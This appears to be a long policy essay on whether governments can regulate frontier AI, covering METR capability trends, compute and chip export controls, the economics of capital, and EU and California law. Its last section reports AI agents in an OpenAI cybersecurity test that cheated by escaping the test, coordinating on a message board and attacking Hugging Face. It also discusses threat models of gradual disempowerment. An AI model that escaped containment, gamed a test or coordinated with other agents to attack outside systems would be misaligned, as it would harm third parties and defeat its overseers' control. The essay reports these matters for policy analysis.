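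Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

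The rivalry continued throughout. The United States tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China shortly before the summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip dispute as unresolved.

So far, the two countries have agreed to exchange information and made a promise about weapons, but they haven't limited how fast anyone develops AI. Washington and Moscow began in a similar way. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. That August they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from the fallout. They took another nine years to agree on any limit to their long-range missiles.

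## Whether governments can act in time and independently

The last premise of the futility argument is that governments are too slow to act in time and too dependent on capitalism to act against it. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from a nuclear test ban to a limit on long-range missiles, which would be far too long for AI.

The governor on a steam engine, one of Land's examples of negative feedback, can fail in two ways. Two heavy balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a lever that partly closes the steam valve. If the balls respond too slowly, the engine may break before the valve closes. If somebody connects the lever the wrong way round, a faster engine opens the valve further. A government could likewise be too slow to restrain AI, or so dependent on the AI industry that it helps the industry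 grow whatever the risk.

### How far AI gets before a law takes effect

Land thinks the time for decisions is shrinking, and he counts the paralysis of institutions as part of the acceleration. He gave no numbers, but it is easy to compare the speed of a technology with that of a government. If an AI ability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *t* months to pass and take effect, the ability will double *t*/*d* times in that time.

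Suppose the ability doubles every four months. If a law takes four years from the start of drafting to take effect, the ability will have doubled 12 times by then, making it about 4,000 times larger. It would be only 1.4 times larger after two months, which is the longest officials would need to trigger a faster kind of rule. Four years is realistic for a major law, since the European Union took slightly longer to get from proposing its AI Act to applying the rules for general-purpose models.

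The best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it would complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The AI itself is usually several times faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimated doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

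| Doubling time | Growth before a 48-month law takes effect | Growth before a two-month rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | About 175 times | 1.2 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | About 2,300 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months (the example above) | About 4,100 times | 1.4 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | About 90,000 times | 1.6 times |

The people drafting a four-year law can't know what it will apply to, even if they know the trend quite well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a 10% change in a doubling time of 131 days would turn the 2,300 in the table into anything from 1,100 to 5,400. People who can act within two months avoid this problem because they hardly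 need a forecast.

If a model's time horizon becomes 2,300 times longer, a model that could manage a one-hour task can now manage one that would take a person more than a year of full-time work. This doesn't mean that the model is 2,300 times as dangerous or as clever. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

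METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's newest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

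*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. When the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on the tests, a factor of 33 would put its performance at real work about five doublings, or 22 months, behind its test results. Naam thinks it is improving more slowly at real work.

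So governments may have a couple of years longer than the table suggests to prepare for AI that can do messy work, such as running a company. They probably don't have that extra time to prepare for cyberattacks, because success at breaking into a computer is easy to check.

### Whether the time is shrinking

Steady doubling is bad for slow laws, but it doesn't shrink the time for decisions. If the doubling time stays at 131 days and a law takes four years to make, AI ability will grow about 2,300-fold in that time, whether drafting starts in 2026 or 2036. Land can be right that the time for decisions is shrinking only if the doubling time falls.

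Some evidence from one company, Anthropic, suggests that the time governments have to act is shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

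The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for the pace of progress to double, researchers' work has to speed up by much more than that. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both experiments and thought, and if the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to become four to nine times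 as fast, the square of the increase in methods. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and guesses a figure of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

If time horizons also started doubling twice as fast, every 65 days, each number in the table would be squared. By the time a law that took four years was in place, time horizons would be about five million times longer. For a rule that took two months, they would be 1.9 times longer, which is worse than 1.4 but still manageable. If the doubling also kept getting faster, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, about three years before the four-year law would arrive.

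That supports Land's view that the time available for decisions can shrink, but he treats the time needed to make them as fixed, and it can shrink too. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after it was introduced in Parliament. Frightened legislators can act very quickly, though this leaves them little time to read what they are passing.

### Acting before anyone knows what to do

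A government that acts quickly may still do the wrong thing. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to the fact that a new technology's effects usually become clear only when people use it widely, and by then businesses and habits have grown up around it.

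Keeping asbestos out of buildings, for example, would have cost little, but the cancers it causes usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres. By the time Britain banned the last type in 1999, asbestos was in the walls and ceilings of thousands of schools, and much of it is still there.

Collingridge's dilemma seems to leave no good moment to regulate, so Land's readers could cite it, but Collingridge himself wanted people to choose technologies and policies that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, likewise draw on his work to ask how to hold innovators accountable.

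AI is unusual because people described many of its possible harms long before it could cause them. A developer can also test a model for some dangerous abilities before releasing it, whereas testing a building could not have shown that asbestos causes cancer. A release is often easy to reverse if the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can switch the model off. But the company can't take back parameters it has published, so Collingridge would advise taking the most care over publishing them.

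### Rules that are ready in advance

Governments can do much of the slow work beforehand. A legislature can pass a law that takes effect when something measurable happens, or let an agency write and update the technical standards. It can also give officials emergency powers that they may never use.

Stock exchanges have had a rule of the first kind since the crash of 1987. If the main American share index falls 7% during the day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, without anyone having to decide to stop trading. An automatic rule also helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when computers were selling too fast for people to step in. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

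Delegation has helped governments regulate new drugs, whose makers can alter a molecule slightly each time one is banned. Since 2011 British ministers have been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while experts study it. The makers kept inventing others, so in 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and coffee. An AI rule that names particular models or techniques would probably go out of date as quickly as a ban on a single drug, so a rule that describes what a model can do would work better.

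Anthropic already has its own rule with a threshold. According to Cotra, its safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated once the company sees its models improve, or expects them to, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In early November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, the company said in a securities filing that it had, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

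A company that applies its own threshold can decide the doubtful cases in its own favour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. If time horizons double every 131 days, they would have grown by a factor of 1.8 in between.

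Getting access causes more of such delays than the tests themselves. METR says measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one or two weeks, which fits easily into two months. Access takes longer, and METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Anthropic said it had redacted the public version of the report because the details could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but an agency could read them in confidence, as bank supervisors read banks' accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.

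Prepared powers also need someone willing to use them. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the second to do so in five months. Aviation regulators everywhere already had the power to ground the plane. China did so on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The American regulator, which had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, waited until 13 March. Three days is still quick, and the law did not cause the delay.

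### Punishment without a plot

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in "The Market as Prison" (1982) how governments can come to protect business without bribes or threats. Suppose a company plans to build a $1 billion data centre that will earn $100 million a year, and it needs a return of at least 8%. A state passes a safety rule that costs the company $30 million a year. The return falls from 10% to 7%, so the company drops the plan. Builders lose work, voters blame the governor, and the next governor is wary of similar rules.

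The company hasn't tried to punish anybody. Lindblom thought this lack of intent made the market "an extraordinary system for repressing change", since people only have to mind their own business for it to work. He also thought the market limits what people are prepared to consider, because they come to treat it as fixed and assume that only other things can be adjusted.

Lindblom's argument is close to Land's picture of a process that nobody commands, and much easier to test. If Lindblom is right, the pressure on a government depends on how much investment a rule would drive away, which varies a great deal. The political scientist David Vogel objected that American business had lost many of its big political fights around 1970, when Congress passed strict laws on clean air and workplace safety. Companies complained about the cost, but most stayed because they wanted American customers.

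AI companies also want American customers, so building their next data centre abroad won't exempt them from a rule that applies to every model sold in the United States. They can't easily move their existing data centres either, because they could ship the chips but not the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a typical training campus costs about $8.2 billion, a third of which goes on property and power supply.

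### How much the economy depends on AI

A government would find it hard to restrain AI if the economy depended on it, as people sometimes say America's does. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tested that claim with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But the United States imports most of the equipment, and imports don't add to American GDP. Furman finds that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it.

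On these figures, GDP would be about $200 billion a year lower without the boom, or roughly $600 for each American. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman says this would be "nothing resembling a recession". He warns that this is just one model, and he leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, finding that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

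So Lindblom's punishment would be fairly mild at present, even if a rule ended the boom, and a rule that only made companies test their models would have a much smaller effect. A fall in share prices might frighten politicians more than one would expect from the GDP figures. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and many voters have their pensions in those shares.

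The dependence is likely to grow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways took. Five of the biggest spenders are on course to invest more in 2026 than their operations bring in, so they rely increasingly on leases and borrowed money. If a future rule made some of these projects worthless, lenders as well as shareholders would lose money, and a government that fears a financial crisis has much less freedom to act than one that fears a brief fall in share prices. This is another case of Collingridge's dilemma, so a rule will probably be easier to introduce in 2027 than in 2032.

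### Money in elections

AI companies and investors also try to influence governments deliberately. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Although $100 million is a lot of money in American politics, Van Nieuwerburgh's five big spenders would invest that much in a little over an hour at their projected 2026 rate of over $800 billion a year.

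The fund follows the example of Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry set up. Fairshake and its allies spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the senator who chaired the banking committee. Brown lost, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump won his state by 11 points, but other politicians will have noticed how much the industry spent against him.

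Some AI industry money supports regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But a law that depends on one AI company's money to get through Congress isn't very independent of the industry either.

The industry has also lost when the public was paying attention. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave the industry's supporters part of what they wanted without Congress, but the order can't by itself repeal a state's law, and a later president can withdraw it.

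The Senate vote shows that AI money does not completely control the government. The money probably has more influence over details, such as how an agency defines a dangerous ability, because few voters follow them and AI companies employ most of the experts.

### If states no longer need people

All of this assumes that politicians still need voters. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) what would happen if they needed them less. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

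1. States and markets serve people partly because they can't do without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper, it can replace people in more and more of these roles. Any company or country that refuses to use it falls behind.
3. A state that gets its money from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. They also lose their power to resist it, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs has no effect.
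4. Each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it easier to replace people.
5. People could eventually lose control of their future for good, although no AI ever rebelled and nobody decided that this should happen.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence. Many of their governments get most of their money from selling oil and tax their citizens lightly, and few of them are democracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it stayed one. It saved much of the money in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Pensioners do little of the work and none of the fighting, yet politicians are careful not to upset them because they vote. Institutions can evidently keep protecting people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least if those institutions are strong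 before the money arrives.

The process has hardly begun in the United States, where income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on jobs were small and mixed. If wages started to shrink as a share of the tax base, Kulveit's argument would become much more urgent.

Two AI safety researchers had already described disasters that don't need a single rogue AI. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Paul Christiano argued that AI will make us much better at achieving whatever we can measure, and that doing so will gradually stop giving us what we want. A company's profits, for example, are a rough measure of how much it does for its customers. He expects that companies that optimise hard enough for profit will find they can raise it further by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. A police force could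 similarly learn to reduce the number of crimes people report rather than the number committed.

Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021) imagines companies that increasingly hand over their management to AI. The ones that do so fastest grow fastest, and they soon trade mostly with one another. Their owners get richer for a while, but nobody can follow what the companies are doing, and eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. Critch argues that the process doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one stopped, another would take its place.

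This matches much of Land's picture, in which an impersonal process feeds on itself and eventually no longer needs people. But these authors regard that outcome as a disaster and want to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, keeping people in charge of important decisions, and taxing the income that AI produces. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute, which tested new models.

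Some of the best criticism comes from other safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control gradually if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intends, and Christiano had earlier objected to Critch on similar grounds. For example, a shareholder could ask a faithful AI adviser whether the company was about to use up the drinking water, and then vote to prevent that.

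Faithful advisers may not be enough when the problem comes from competition between companies. In Scott Alexander's lake of fish farms, an honest adviser would tell each farmer that switching off the filter saves money. It would also tell all of them that they would be better off with a rule that made everyone use one. The advice would help only if the farmers could still get such a rule passed, so Greenblatt's objection is another reason to keep governments able to pass rules.

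### Property by permission

Capital depends on governments too, because the law creates it. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues in *The Code of Capital* (2019) that a piece of land or an idea becomes capital only when the law gives its owner special protection. That protection might, for example, rank the owner's claim ahead of other people's or let it survive a bankruptcy.

If an AI company with $1 billion of assets does $10 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose what they invested, but the victims can't normally take the shareholders' houses. The other $9 billion falls on the victims or the public. Shareholders have this protection because legislatures granted it, mostly in the nineteenth century, and a legislature could make it conditional on insurance or safety tests.

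Pistor doesn't think this puts governments firmly in charge. Lawyers can often choose which country's law applies to a contract, and much of the world's finance uses the law of England or New York. A small country that tightened its rules might lose business. But England and New York would be hard to avoid if they acted together, so her account suggests that an effective rule would have to apply in both.

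The economic historian Karl Polanyi made a similar argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He thought governments had built the free market deliberately, for example by cutting poor relief in 1834 so that people had to take whatever work they could find. The protests and protective laws that followed, such as the ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile mills in 1847, came from many groups with no common plan. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. Land takes almost the opposite view, that the market is spontaneous and the state interferes with it. If Polanyi is right, the negative feedback is as natural a part of capitalism as the growth. It isn't always benign, though, and he counted fascism among the reactions to the market.

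Land conceded part of this when he told Lê that owners keep their property by political permission. He was drawing on Yarvin's idea of sovereign property, which he considers as important a breakthrough as anything in Marx. Sovereign property is property its owner can hold without anybody's permission, as a state holds its territory. Shares, factories and bank accounts are only secondary property, because their owners need that permission. Land criticises libertarians for describing how markets would work without politics, which he thinks is impossible. He says a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital defends itself politically.

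By this test no AI company has sovereign property. Each one relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to guard its data centres, and if the American government ordered one to shut down, it would have no army to resist the order. Yarvin's remedy is a state that is a corporation. Land finds the idea fascinating, but he thinks the question of how to make capital politically secure matters more than Yarvin's answer. That question wouldn't arise if capital were already beyond political control.

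## What frontier AI rules can take hold of, and what they have done so far

Even a government with power over AI companies needs something it can measure before it can enforce a rule. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), written when neither Europe nor the United States had a law for the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues listed what a regulator would need. The list included safety standards that are kept up to date, and registration and reporting by developers, so that officials know who is training what. It also included a way to make companies comply, because they thought self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public.

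Their proposed standards were modest. Developers would assess a model's risks before releasing it, let outsiders examine it, take the results into account when deciding whether to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Several governments have since made some of these steps compulsory. They have not adopted the strictest option, licensing, so nobody in Europe or the United States needs a licence to train a frontier model.

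### Why regulators look at chips

People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, which makes them hard to control, whereas chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute the best place for a government to intervene, because compute is detectable, excludable (a seller can keep it from a particular buyer), quantifiable, and made by very few firms.

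California's frontier AI law, for example, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a developer would need about 30,000 of them running for three months to reach the threshold. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A cluster that size is hard to hide, and a developer can easily work out whether the law applies from the number of chips it used and how long they ran.

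Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Sastry and colleagues point out that individual copies need so little that nobody could find them all, and that thieves running stolen copies may ignore the law. They conclude that rules on how people use AI aren't enough for the worst risks, and that governments also need rules on how companies develop it.

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The revocation reflects American politics, and nothing suggests that the government had found the clusters impossible to count.

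### From a lithography machine to a data centre

An advanced AI chip passes through several bottlenecks on its way to a developer:

1. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, using extreme ultraviolet light. No other company makes them, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop.
2. A chip designer, usually Nvidia, draws up the circuits but doesn't manufacture them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues were writing.
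3. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make the chips. It makes the large majority of the world's most advanced ones.
4. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.
5. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which go mostly to a small number of cloud companies. These use the servers themselves or rent them to AI developers.

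A government could, for example, register chips as they leave the factory or require cloud companies to report very large training runs. The United States has mainly used the supply chain to hold back China. Since October 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine there.

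These controls have left Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, dependent on older manufacturing processes and short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei's computing output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's supply, but its output would still be a ninth of Nvidia's.

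Estimates of the gap vary a great deal, but even the smaller of the two here is very large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's, which implies that Huawei now makes less than a two-hundredth as much.

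### Where the controls leak

Better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2031, which is below both California's threshold and the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The first company to reach a new level of ability will usually still need a huge training run, so a fixed threshold covers the leaders but misses companies that reach the same level a few years later. California has planned for this to some extent. The state's technology department may advise the legislature on redefining which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly's analysis. But Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models, in biology for instance, could be dangerous without using much compute.

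One way around the chip controls is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask a leading model a million hard questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) puts the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about $20 per million tokens of output, a token being a short piece of text. At that price, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost only about $100,000. A company selling access can close suspicious accounts, but customs officers can't stop the answers at the border.

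Smugglers also get some chips through. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which is enough to matter to a start-up but far fewer than the 113,000 that one large Chinese site uses. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing policies without something like the "know your customer" rules that make banks check who their clients are.

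Controls on training come too late once a developer has released a model's weights (its parameters), though they can still affect how many copies people can run.

### Seven per cent of the compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of whether outsiders can detect compute. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of the site and counted the cooling units on the roofs. They used the number and size of the units to estimate how much heat the four buildings could shed, and from that their total electricity use, 286 megawatts. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In one image, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower, and in another, turning fans had left coloured ghosts.

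Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the data centre held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Their 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Satellites are evidently good for finding a data centre but less useful for identifying its chips. They can't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

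The figure compares two sites, so it doesn't mean that China has 7% of America's compute. Two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Cottier and Bye blame export controls for Huawei's weaker chips, but we can't attribute the whole gap to the controls, because Brookings says Chinese developers are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

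Estimates of what would happen without the controls are better evidence of their effect. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best. CFR estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that Chinese companies with access to such chips could build training clusters as good as America's for 50% more money, and it expected the Chinese government to pay part of that. If these estimates are roughly right, a decision in Washington can change China's supply of compute by several years' worth of production. That makes the policy hard to call futile as a way of limiting compute, though it doesn't settle whether the policy makes anyone safer.

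Even with the controls, however, China can train models at frontier scale. At the rate used above, a training run at Horinger could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, while one at Colossus 2 would need less than three days. Horinger can still train a very capable model, but it can't run nearly as many experiments or serve as many customers as Colossus 2.

The compute shortage is clearest when Chinese companies try to serve customers. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

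### Three months behind

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in data centres. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When China's Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, that day was 64 days in the past. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

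The lag depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI's index gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released, in which case the true lag is longer.

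The three-month figure doesn't prove that export controls have failed, because we don't know how far behind Chinese companies would be without the controls. They might be level or ahead. Some of their progress also came from American models, which the chip rules were never meant to cover. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper on compute, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. He thought the compute would matter more in the end, because a country needs it to use AI throughout its economy.

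The lag limits what a government can achieve by regulating only closed models. If a law keeps a dangerous ability out of every American chatbot, an open-weight model may offer the same ability three to ten months later. That delay could still be useful. A company that gets early access to an AI that finds software flaws can use it to repair its own products before attackers have anything as good. A three-month lead helps if the repairs take two months, but not if hospitals take a year to install them.

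### What the law required in December 2026

| Law | Who has to obey | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and respect copyright; for the largest models, also test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
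| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
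| China's rules on generative AI | Companies offering AI services to the public in China | Pass a security assessment and register before launch; control and label content | Fines under other laws, or suspension of the service | August 2023 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a single Californian fine would barely affect it. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion.

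There is some evidence on whether companies obey these laws and whether the laws change their behavior, but no published study shows that any of the laws has made a catastrophe less likely. Such catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so a year without one would be very weak evidence that the laws work.

### Europe

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In principle, it can stop a company from selling a frontier model to about 450 million people.

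But its model evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Still, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just three weeks after the new powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents such companies says that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests suggest that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the largest models had to answer extra questions about risk.

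In 2025, several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the law, while Meta refused. These are signs of compliance, but it is harder to say how much the companies' behavior has changed, because these three were already testing their models and publishing safety policies before the law applied, and their replies to the AI Office aren't public. The office hasn't announced any fines under these rules.

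Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. The postponements that people sometimes cite as evidence that the EU has become less willing to regulate AI apply to other rules. The Commission delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

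Gao also reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament. After OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had got out of a test and broken into another company, Benifei said the EU had learned of this from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### California and the escaped models

The same incident tested California's law, SB 53, and the law did badly. OpenAI had given AI agents a cybersecurity test, and they cheated by breaking out and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

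SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the law recognises four kinds of incident, three of which require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the attack may have met part of that definition, but finds it far less clear that the attack met all of it.

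A report required only after harm has occurred comes too late to prevent that harm, but California can correct this by changing the definition. Airlines routinely report near misses, and the incident gives no reason to think that AI companies couldn't do the same if the law required it.

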